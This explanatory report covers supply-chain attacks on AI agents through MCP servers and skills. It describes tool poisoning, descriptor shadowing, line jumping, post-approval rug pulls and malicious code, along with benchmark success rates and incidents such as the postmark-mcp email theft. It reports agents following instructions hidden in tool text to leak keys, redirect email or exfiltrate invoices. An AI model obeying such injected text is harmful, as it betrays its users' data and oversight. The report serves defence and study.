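# Malicious tools in the AI agent supply chain, and defence by allow-lists and risk scores

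## How AI agents find and call tools

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it act, often over many steps, by calling tools. Tools are functions that perform tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Strangers write many of these tools, and the model uses each one according to a description its author wrote. Installing such a tool therefore means running a stranger's code and showing the model a stranger's text, and a malicious author can do harm through either.

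One defence is an allow-list, which lists the tools an agent may use and excludes all others. Another is a risk score, a number that estimates how dangerous a tool or a call is. Software can use the score to allow the call, refer it to a person or block it. Both defences are easier to judge after seeing what an agent and a tool send each other, shown here with a harmless file reader.

### Installing the tool and listing it

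Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. The project's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits when they released the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

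The host is the program that runs the model, loads the tools and carries out the model's tool calls. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. An MCP server is a program, local or remote, that provides one or more tools to a host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host also creates a "client" for each server to hold the connection. The client is part of the host, so the word "host" can cover both.

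The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers uses a file tool as its example. The user adds a short entry to Claude Desktop's configuration file. The entry contains the command `npx`, which fetches and runs a package, along with the package's name and the folders the server may open, such as the desktop and the downloads folder. A flag in the entry confirms the installation automatically. The entry does not specify a version, so the user has not chosen which release of the code will run. Claude Desktop launches the server when it restarts and every time it opens after that.

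Once the server is running, the host sends it a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a tool descriptor for each tool, meaning the name, written description and input schema that tell the model what the tool does and how to call it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, sets out the format. A descriptor for a simple file reader could look like this:

```json
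{
  "name": "read_file",
  "title": "Read a file",
  "description": "Returns the contents of one text file. Use it when the user asks about a file in an allowed folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Full path of the file"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
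}
```

The model uses the `name` to call the tool, while the `title` is a label shown to the user. The `description` is free text about what the tool does and when to use it. The `inputSchema` defines the arguments, in this case a single required file path. Each argument can also have a description, so a tool's author can put prose in several places. The `annotations` are optional claims about behaviour, in this case that the tool changes nothing. A descriptor may also include icons and a schema for the output.

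A tool's name identifies it only within its own server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and according to the specification, even the servers' names may be the same, so a host that combines several servers should add its own identifier. A server may change its tools over time and may offer different tools to callers with different credentials. It can notify subscribed hosts of changes, but the protocol does not guarantee delivery, and the maintainers advise hosts to keep requesting the tool list as well.

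### From the descriptor to the result

The host then places the descriptors in the model's context, which is all the text the model processes when it generates its next words. If the user has connected several servers, the host normally merges their tools into one list. A host with many tools can load descriptors only as they become relevant.

According to *Define tools*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, when a developer supplies tools to a Claude model, the company's interface builds a system prompt, the opening text that sets the model's task. The tool definitions come before the developer's own instructions in that prompt. Anthropic also tells tool developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs, and suggests writing at least three or four sentences for each tool.

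A tool's code never enters the model's context. The model therefore relies entirely on descriptions when it selects a tool, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *TRUSTDESC*. If a description is wrong, through carelessness or malice, the model has nothing to check it against when it chooses.

Suppose the user asks what a file of meeting notes contains. On each turn, the model either answers directly or calls a tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, it calls a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the answer is not already in the context. Here the request matches the file reader's description, so the model writes a short structured message with the name `read_file` and the path of the notes. The model only writes this message; the host parses it, works out which server offers the tool, and sends that server a `tools/call` request. The server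 then opens the file and returns its text.

The host then adds the result to the conversation, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool. For tools that run on the developer's side, Anthropic instructs developers to return the result in a new user message. If a tool reads a file, the file's contents, which anyone might have written, are labelled as a tool result but appear in the part of the conversation that otherwise holds the user's own words.

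A person or a program can step in before the host carries out a call. In the guide's example, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each file operation. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Some organisations also put a gateway, a program that checks each call, between the agent and its tools. The protocol does not provide these safeguards itself. The Model Context Protocol specification's overview says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also that MCP cannot itself enforce such principles, so practice varies. The maintainers' post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the machine.

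Tool descriptors can also affect the model's behaviour before the user has seen any call to approve. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that descriptors enter the context as soon as the host connects to a server, before the model has called any tool.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell documentation from instructions

Databases that use the query language SQL have a good defence against a similar problem. A programmer can send the command and the user's data separately, and the database engine will then never treat the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no such separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, and nothing in that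 process marks one part as an instruction and another as material to read.

Developers can train a model to prioritize certain instructions, or put markers around text that it should treat as data. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but thinks they may never remove the weakness, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its authority can induce to misuse that authority.

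Tool descriptors are harder to filter than his example of a CV in which a job applicant hides an instruction. A filter could at least treat any instruction in a CV as suspicious, because a CV has no reason to direct the model. But a descriptor is useless unless it directs the model. The sentence in the file reader's description about when to use it is both documentation and instruction. Tool poisoning means placing instructions in a descriptor so that a model reading it acts against the user. A line advising the model to call some other tool first might be tool poisoning or sound advice about the order of work, and both can have the same grammar and tone.

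The protocol's trust rules only partly solve this problem. Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the specification's overview extends this caution to descriptions of tool behaviour generally. A host can apply the rule to annotations by ignoring a claim that a tool is read-only and asking the user anyway. This is prudent because, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers note, a server can make that claim and still delete files. But if a host ignored the written description, the model would have little idea what the tool was for.

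Much then depends on which servers count as trusted, and the maintainers leave each host to decide. They acknowledge that most hosts trust a server once it is installed. Installing the file reader meant adding a few lines to a configuration file.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Its whole purpose is to direct the model. Users find and install skills, like MCP servers, through registries, which are public or private catalogues. For example, *MCP Best Practices*, a skill in the public registry ClawHub, can be installed with a single command. It includes an instruction to use the skill whenever the agent builds an MCP server, reviews one for security or does any of several related jobs. The MCP project also lists an optional extension for delivering skills through the protocol, so one server may supply both tools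 and skills.

### Whose permissions the tool has

A local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. According to the guide to the file server, that server can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The allowed folders in the configuration do not restrict a malicious server, because the host only passes them to the server as arguments, and the server's code has to enforce them.

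A malicious local server can also do harm without any action by the model, because its code starts running when the host launches it. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns of harmful start-up commands in a configuration and harmful code in the server. It requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command in full and wait for approval. It also recommends, but does not require, running local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges.

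A remote server runs on someone else's machine, which the host reaches over the network. The server cannot open the user's files directly, but it receives the arguments the host sends and can use any account access the user has granted it, such as access to a code repository. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, therefore see data access as the main concern with remote servers and direct control of the user's machine as the greater danger with local ones. The first version of MCP had no authorisation framework, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, cautions that servers from the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that later versions have dropped.

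Local and remote servers are not fully separate, because descriptors and results from every server enter the same context. A remote server with no access to the user's disk can still send text that influences how the model uses the local file reader. The MCP maintainers therefore regard risk as a property of the whole session. They observe that the safety of a tool that searches email depends on what other tools the agent has.

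### Who can alter a tool

A tool's author writes both the code and the descriptor, and can put something harmful in either from the first release. If the author leaves, a new maintainer can publish updates under a name that users already trust, as can anyone who steals the maintainer's credentials. If nobody takes over, flaws stay unrepaired. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers are no longer actively maintained and advises organisations to choose supported projects.

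Most servers load packages written by other people, called dependencies, which run with the same permissions as the server. Someone who controls a dependency can change what the file reader does without editing its descriptor or its own source code.

A registry's operators influence which code a user receives under a given name. Some systems automatically look up tool names in public registries, and according to the NSA, attackers have used matching names to get their own code loaded instead of the intended tool. The agency suggests that organisations run servers locally where they can, and list the ones they have chosen in an internal registry.

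The operator and hosting provider of a remote server control the machine on which the tool runs. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that a remote operator can change a tool's description at any time without any action by the user, whereas a local server changes through a package update. The update gives the user a chance to review the changes, although Schneider doubts that many people do. A configuration that names no version, like the file reader's, reduces that chance because a new release can arrive without anyone deciding to install it.

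Hosts often fail to ask the user for approval again when a tool changes. The NSA found that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities, or access to more data, without the user approving the change or knowing about it.

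## Ways a malicious tool can take over an agent's work

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes 12 types of attack by malicious tools, based on the stage of the agent's work at which each acts. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) distinguishes 25 by separating root causes and points of entry. A person deciding which tools to allow can use five broader kinds: instructions hidden in a descriptor, a name or description that gets a tool chosen over a legitimate one, a descriptor that influences calls to other tools, a change made after approval, and harmful code in a tool with a benign description. A malicious server can combine several of these.

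### Instructions hidden in a descriptor

Invariant Labs, a security company, published the first disclosure of tool poisoning, *MCP Security Notification*, on 1 April 2025. Its researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers. The tool's descriptor included an extra text argument and instructions to fill it, without telling the user, with the contents of files holding the user's credentials and private keys. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and used it for a simple sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server.

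Only this tool's descriptor was malicious. The code added the numbers and returned the right answer, so it would have looked harmless to anyone who inspected it. The agent carried out the theft, using file access the user had given it for other work. Sandboxing the tool would not have kept the instructions out, because the descriptor reaches the model wherever the tool's code runs.

Hidden instructions in a tool's descriptor can take effect at two points. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the model uses the main description while planning which tool to call, and the argument descriptions while writing the call. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole descriptor.

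Reading the descriptor does not protect against instructions in a tool's results. Zhang and colleagues describe results disguised as user messages, results that report a false error and instruct the agent to take some action to fix it, and results that direct the agent to another malicious tool. Even a legitimate tool can return such text if it fetches a web page or file that an attacker wrote.

In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor asked the user for confirmation before running the tool. But its window showed a simplified view of the call, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key, so the user appeared to be approving an addition. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that confirmation prompts in general let the user check an action but not what led the model to propose it.

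Hidden instructions are best caught before the user approves a tool, when the text is already available to read. Some are written in characters that a screen does not display, although no attempt of that sort worked in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. A bigger difficulty is that users rarely see the full descriptor. Shaikh and Montaruli also examined the code of eleven agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build hosts, and found no deliberate check on descriptions in any of them.

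They also sent five reports of related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's developers replied that their framework is supposed to pass on exactly what the server supplies. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet third-party servers themselves. In practice, this leaves vetting to whoever installs the tool.

### Winning selection over an honest tool

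An attacker can also benefit without giving the model improper instructions. If the model chooses the attacker's tool for a job, the tool receives whatever data the job requires, such as a confidential document to translate, and can return a false answer.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the wording of a description affects which tool a model chooses. They gave models a request and two tools with the same function, one with its original description and the other with an edited one. They ran each comparison in both orders because models can favour whichever tool comes first. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in about 80% of tests and the second in about 14%. With the strongest combination of edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, both now old models, used the edited tool more than ten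 times as often as the original.

The edits changed only the tools' descriptions. The most effective single edit was a sentence claiming that the tool was the best for its purpose and should have priority. Saying that the tool was actively maintained also helped, and GPT-4.1 chose tools more often when their descriptions mentioned well-known companies.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a program that repeatedly revised a tool's name as well as its description, which raised the tool's share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%. An attacker can also imitate a trusted tool. Zhang and colleagues use "name collision" for an attack in which the malicious tool has almost the same name as a trusted one, perhaps with a version number added, and the model picks the wrong tool. They distinguish this from preference manipulation, in which the attacker copies the trusted tool's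 description and adds promotional text.

These attacks take effect when the model chooses a tool. The user sees the agent use a tool that looks right for the task, perhaps one whose name differs from the familiar one by a few characters. The call may contain nothing unusual.

A host can stop the simplest imitations by refusing duplicate tool names. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli studied, does this, so it blocked all 14 of their test scenarios in which a malicious tool reused a legitimate name. The researchers consider this protection incidental because the framework does not check the content of tool descriptions. A malicious tool with a similar but not identical name would pass.

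If an allow-list contains only one tool for each job, the model cannot choose an imitation unless the person compiling the list picked it. Promotional language is weak evidence of malice because honest developers also want models to choose their tools. One of the edits that increased tool usage in Faghih and colleagues' experiments was adding a usage example, which MCP's own guidance recommends.

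### Influencing calls to other tools

A malicious tool can do harm even if the model never selects it. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that offered a calculator. The calculator's descriptor contained false information about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead, without needing to call the calculator.

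*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) explains that a false statement in one tool's descriptor can change the arguments the model writes for another tool, because the model has read both descriptors. In the paper's tests, the attack worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. These hosts carried out the altered calls without further checks.

The user sees little evidence of the attack. Invariant Labs noted that the changed email address appeared in the agent's log only in the arguments of the call. Hosts often hide these arguments. In the tests reported in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, every host except Cline showed only a short summary by default.

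Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing, but *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP attacks and defences, uses "tool shadowing" to mean imitating a trusted tool.

On 21 April 2025, Trail of Bits showed that a server can act before the model calls any of its tools, and named the technique "line jumping". In the firm's example, text in a descriptor led the model to add a command to the shell commands it wrote, which let every account on the machine read and change files in the user's home folder. The hosts and models the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

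Line jumping gets around two of MCP's protections. The protocol requires consent before a tool runs, but the malicious tool does not have to run for the attack to work. MCP also keeps servers from communicating directly, but the model can follow one server's instructions when it calls another server's tools.

Trail of Bits doubted that users would catch the result. Some coding tools run commands without asking, and people often consult an agent about subjects they do not know well, so they may miss a harmful addition to a plausible command. The firm suggested that a server could use the same method to send a user's code to an attacker, introduce weaknesses into code that the model writes, or suppress security alerts. It did not report testing these attacks.

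The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the session, so each request is now independent, as Model Context Protocol explained at its release. Trail of Bits had said the danger began at the moment of connection, but it now begins when the host loads the tool list.

Checking calls to the malicious tool may reveal nothing, because the agent may never call it. A reviewer might notice before approval that a calculator's descriptor discusses email, although honest descriptors also mention other tools. Once the descriptor is in use, the best remaining chance of detecting the attack is to compare each call's arguments with the user's request. In the email experiment, this comparison would have shown the wrong recipient.

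### Changing a tool after approval

Invariant Labs warned that a server can present a harmless tool descriptor, then replace it with a malicious one after the user approves it. The company called this a "rug pull" and compared it to a known problem with the Python Package Index, a public repository of software packages, where an attacker can publish a package and later add harmful code.

The attacker can change the descriptor, the code or both. A new descriptor takes effect when the host next loads the tool list. The frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study load it at most once per session. New code takes effect the next time it runs. The tool's name can stay the same, so if the host does not ask for approval again, the user sees no sign of the change.

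A change after approval is especially hard to notice when the new descriptor works through another tool. The NSA describes a demonstration with a trusted server for WhatsApp and a second, malicious server. The malicious server offered a harmless descriptor at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new descriptor led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server. Invariant Labs observed that, with such a combination of servers, the log the user sees may contain only trusted tools.

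Developers disagree about who should catch these changes. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks compares a descriptor with the version it loaded before. They reported this to the maintainers of the MCP development kit, who rejected the report, arguing that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls and that a notification the attacker controls would not protect anyone.

A host can't rely on a server to notify it when a tool's descriptor changes, because a malicious server can choose not to. Reviewing calls may also miss an attack, because a malicious descriptor can work through calls to trusted tools, with arguments that the user may never see. A host can detect a change without the server's cooperation by storing a fingerprint, a short code computed from the descriptor, and checking it each time it loads the tool. A mismatch shows that the descriptor has changed,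 but not whether the change is malicious.

### Harmful code behind an honest description

Some malicious tools carry out the attack in their code. The descriptor reads normally and the model makes a reasonable call, but the code does something else, or something extra. For example, a tool that searches the user's files could also send each search to an outside server. Even a model that refuses every hidden instruction would not prevent this, because the descriptor contains none.

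The underlying problem is that a tool's description may not match what the tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as inconsistent if its described functions differ from those it performs, or if running it has any effect that the description does not disclose. Such effects include sending sensitive data elsewhere, changing files or permissions, and using large amounts of computing power or storage.

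The paper's automated comparison of code and descriptions found inconsistencies in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. About 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. The most common problem, in about 35% of the cases, was a description that promised more than the code could do. Undisclosed effects made up about a quarter. These figures do not measure malice, because developers may forget to update a description or leave out behaviour that they consider unimportant. For example, a weather tool described in the paper also stores the user's city and reports the query to an analytics service. An honest developer might add this to improve recommendations, but the user would still not know about it.

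Harmful code can run when the model calls the tool or, on a local server, as soon as the server starts. The user may still get a correct result and see a confirmation window that describes the call accurately. A false annotation can also keep that window from appearing. According to the Model Context Protocol's post on annotations, a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server has labelled read-only. The protocol treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive by default, so a malicious author has a reason to add a false label.

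If a tool's code is available, a reviewer can compare it with the description before approving the tool. The user of a remote server cannot tell which code the operator is running, and the operator can change that code without changing the descriptor or its fingerprint. The remaining option is to monitor or restrict what the tool does. The MCP maintainers advise relying on network controls or sandboxing, not annotations, to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

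| Kind of attack | What the attacker alters | When it takes effect | What the user sees | Check that could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a descriptor | The main description or the text about arguments | When the model plans or writes a call | An ordinary task, often with shortened arguments | Reading or scanning the whole descriptor before approval |
| Winning selection over an honest tool | The name, or promotional text in the description | When the model chooses a tool | A suitable tool, perhaps with a familiar-looking name | Comparing names with those of approved tools; allowing one tool per job |
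| Influencing calls to other tools | Text about how another tool works | When the model uses the other tool | Only the trusted tool at work | Reading the descriptor; comparing each call's arguments with the request |
| Change after approval | The descriptor, the code or both | When the host next loads the descriptor or the new code runs | Usually nothing | Comparing the tool with the approved version |
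| Harmful code behind an honest description | The code | When the server starts or the tool runs | Often a correct result | Comparing code with description; monitoring file and network access |

### Microsoft's invoice scenario

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft published an illustrative scenario in which an attacker uses hidden instructions and a change made after approval to steal a company's financial records. Microsoft names no affected organisation, but says the techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents.

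In the scenario, a finance team has used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that helps analysts with supplier invoices. The agent has three tools. A server for Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, holds the approved supplier records, and an Outlook connector handles correspondence. The third, an outside company's server, checks suppliers' bank details against an external database. The lead owner of the service reviewed and approved this server, but nobody carried out a separate security review.

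The first phase begins when a developer publishes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and its summary for users stay the same, but its description for the model now has instructions hidden among what looks like formatting advice. Under these instructions, the agent must retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its request for a bank-details check, supposedly to detect fraud.

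In the second phase, the new description takes effect. MCP passes on changes to descriptors automatically, and the team's configuration does not require anyone to approve the tool again.

The third phase starts when an analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the hidden instructions, collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the bank-details check, and the analyst sees no sign of this.

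In the fourth phase, the server returns a believable confirmation and secretly passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst receives a normal answer. According to Microsoft, there may be no alert with default settings.

Each step looked authorised. The altered description came from a server the team had approved. The agent queried Dataverse with the analyst's permissions, so the database's access rules allowed the request. It then sent the summary to a server on the allow-list.

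The allow-list worked as intended, because it let the agent contact that server and the server was still the same one. But the developer had replaced the server's description after the team approved the server. The team's rules also did not cover the combination of steps. The analyst could read the invoices and the agent could contact the server, but nobody had approved sending the invoices to the server.

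A security review at the start would not have found the hidden instructions, because the developer had not yet added them, but it could have identified a dangerous combination of capabilities. Model Context Protocol's post on annotations cites what the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the content can trick it into sending out the private data. The invoice agent had all three as soon as the team connected the outside server, which supplied both untrusted text and a way to send data out.

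The attack was easier to detect after the update. Comparing the tool's new description with the approved one would have revealed the change before any analyst used the tool. The agent's request to the tool then included a summary of thirty invoices, far more than a question about one supplier required. Microsoft matches its own security products to these points in the attack. The scenario assumes that the model follows the hidden instructions, and models differ widely in how often they do.

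Shaikh and Montaruli reported a weakness in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. The company's security response centre rejected the report, arguing that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. But the finance team in the invoice scenario also trusted its server, and had no obvious reason to stop trusting it until a developer changed the description.

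## What tests and recorded cases show about the danger

Researchers have measured the danger of malicious tools by attacking agents in tests, and security companies have caught attackers distributing such tools to the public. The tests mostly concern text that misleads a model, but in the recorded cases ordinary malicious code did most of the harm.

### What the tests counted

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Two benchmarks from 2025 report it but define success differently.

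*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested only tool poisoning. The researchers collected 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. They had language models write poisoned tools to suit each server, then checked the results by hand, which gave 1,348 test cases in total. In each test, the model had the server's genuine tools and one poisoned tool in its context, and received an ordinary request, such as to create a file or send an email. The poisoned tool's descriptor directed the model to misuse a genuine tool, for example by reading a private key or changing the email's recipient.

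The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the malicious action. They judged only the call, not its consequences. If the model called the poisoned tool instead, they recorded a failure, because the attack would have been less stealthy. They left invalid responses out of the calculation.

MCP Security Bench (MSB), by Zhang and colleagues, covers more of the exchange between agent and tool, including the results a tool returns. The researchers took 304 legitimate tools from 25 servers and made 405 malicious tools by altering names, descriptions, arguments or results. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attack goals to make 2,000 tests. The tools actually ran, and the researchers judged success by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards, for example for changes to sensitive data.

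### How often the attacks worked

The attacks in MCPTox succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The average covers 20 settings across 16 models, because Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%.

The most successful attacks in MCPTox changed only an argument in the model's tool call, such as the address on an email. They worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that made the model add an unrelated action to the user's task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the call still matches what the user asked for.

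MSB's average was 40.4%, across ten models and 12 kinds of attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average of any model, 60.9%. (The paper's introduction gives a peak of 75.83%, which does not match its table of results.)

The two averages are close, but they cover different sets of attacks. MSB's nearest equivalent to MCPTox is an attack that consists only of instructions in a tool's description, and its average was 20.2%. The table below gives MSB's results for six of the ten models, as percentages. The last column is the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.

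| Model | Instructions in the description | Unnecessary argument | Result posing as the user | All 12 kinds of attack | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 0.3 | 37.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9 | 93.8 | 46.9 | 52.5 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 92.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 36.3 | 7.5 | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 95.0 | 91.8 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
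| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Average of all ten | 20.2 | 76.5 | 45.7 | 40.4 | 56.5 |

The most successful attack used a tool that asked for an argument it did not need. In the paper's example, the argument is the name of the language model, which is far less sensitive than a private key. The success rate counts both leaks equally, so it is a poor guide to how much harm an attack would do.

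GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool results disguised as user messages, but it followed nearly half the instructions in tool descriptions. This may be because a model can learn to distrust instructions in results but needs the descriptions to use the tools.

Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 61.8% of the time on average in MCPTox, but the model followed only 2.6% of the instructions that MSB placed in tool descriptions. MSB added a bare command to an ordinary description, while MCPTox gave a plausible reason for each malicious action. The benchmarks also judge success differently, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

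Other results in MCPTox show how much an attack's success depends on its wording. Wang and colleagues took commands that an older benchmark had placed in tools' results and moved them into tool descriptions, where they had almost no effect. Adding emphatic phrases to the poisoned descriptions raised the average success rate only slightly, and one phrase reduced the success rate of attacks that alter arguments from 47.7% to 6.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A low score is therefore evidence of resistance to the tested wording, which a real attacker can keep revising. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise their attacks against any particular defence.

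### Capability, refusal and the age of the models

MSB and MCPTox both conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. These attacks depend on the model carrying out the attacker's instructions, and a weak model may fail at that just as it fails at the user's task. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average attack success rate in MSB, but it completed only about a third of the user tasks. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest.

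However, more capable models are not always more vulnerable. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b, and the largest model, Qwen3-235b, was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32b. In MSB, GPT-5 completed nearly as many user tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks on it succeeded much less often.

Zhang and colleagues score each model by multiplying the share of user tasks it completes under attack by the share of attacks that fail. They call the product net resilient performance. GPT-5 scored highest of the ten models, at about 53% (0.843 × 0.628). DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 34% (0.864 × 0.391).

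Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier, a smaller model trained to detect risky tool use, as a defence. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but it also blocked legitimate work, and the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.5% to 48.9%. Average net resilient performance rose only slightly, from 33.7% to 34.9%, and GPT-5's fell from 53.0% to 46.7%.

Models rarely resisted an attack by recognising it. In MCPTox, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. In most failed attacks, the model carried on with the user's request as though the malicious text were absent. The user is safe for the moment but gets no warning, so the poisoned tool stays installed. In a further 18.9% of failures, the model acted on the malicious text but called the poisoned tool itself, so the headline attack success rate understates how often the text influenced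 a model. None of MSB's three measures counts refusals.

The newest models in either benchmark date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Newer models may be more resistant because of later training, though some may be easier to exploit because they are more capable, so the percentages are poor estimates for a current agent. The benchmarks are better evidence that these attacks can work on many models and that results depend heavily on the model and the wording.

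### An email tool that copied every message

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark kept its official MCP server on GitHub. A developer unconnected to the company copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. Postmark said it had not published its own server on npm before the incident, so people who looked for it there could easily have mistaken the copy for the official server.

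Fifteen versions of the copy worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. According to Koi, nothing else changed, so the tool's description contained no trace of the attack. The model wrote a normal call, so a confirmation window would have shown nothing wrong, and the email still reached its intended recipient.

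ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates the tool's first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. Koi, however, describes the tool as having earned its users' trust over a long period. If ThaiCERT's date is right, the 15 harmless versions show only that the developer could publish quickly, and a long list of releases is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

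The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, each at a different organisation. It therefore estimated that about 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, put the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Neither source counted actual victims, and some downloads may not correspond to users.

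Koi's automated scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour when version 1.0.16 appeared, and the company's researchers then examined the code. Koi sells this kind of scanning, and its report promotes the product. The developer did not answer when the researchers contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads but did not remove the copies people had already installed.

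### Skills that turned malicious after publication

An attacker used a similar delay in July 2026, this time changing both text and code. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes copied skills for the popular AI tool Paperclip on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

On 2 July, the attacker copied Paperclip's public code into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, where they began to gain installs while still harmless. The attacker added malicious code to another part of the repository on 6 July and malicious setup instructions to the skills on 11 July. That day, the skills were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills, with 46,600 installs across six of them.

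The new instructions led the agent to download and run a program as part of setting up Paperclip. The program searched the computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. On a Mac or Unix machine it checked 127 locations, including those used by cloud services, code repositories and AI coding tools. On 30 July the attacker made it possible for the malicious code to also run automatically when someone installed the copied software.

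The skills' main files described legitimate work, so a reviewer who read only those files would have found nothing wrong. The malicious instructions were in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred the agent to one another and eventually to this guide. The guide also warned agents against the genuine Paperclip package and presented the attacker's version as the only supported one.

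By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills, but the number of victims is unknown. Zenity Labs cautions that the total does not count unique users. It combines installs of skills that came from the same repository and often referred to one another, and some of the installs predate the malicious instructions.

Zenity's researchers found the skills on 1 August while analysing a large batch for a conference talk. They ran the skills under observation and saw the malicious program arrive and collect credentials. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but copies may survive on users' machines and in other catalogues. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August, adds that Zenity found dozens of other skills that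 behaved maliciously or dangerously.

The attacker also put variants of the credential-stealing program in two packages on the Python Package Index. Other defenders caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills remained available for three weeks after the attacker added the malicious instructions. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that in mid-2026 defenders were watching Python packages much more closely than skills.

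### Servers that attacked as soon as they started

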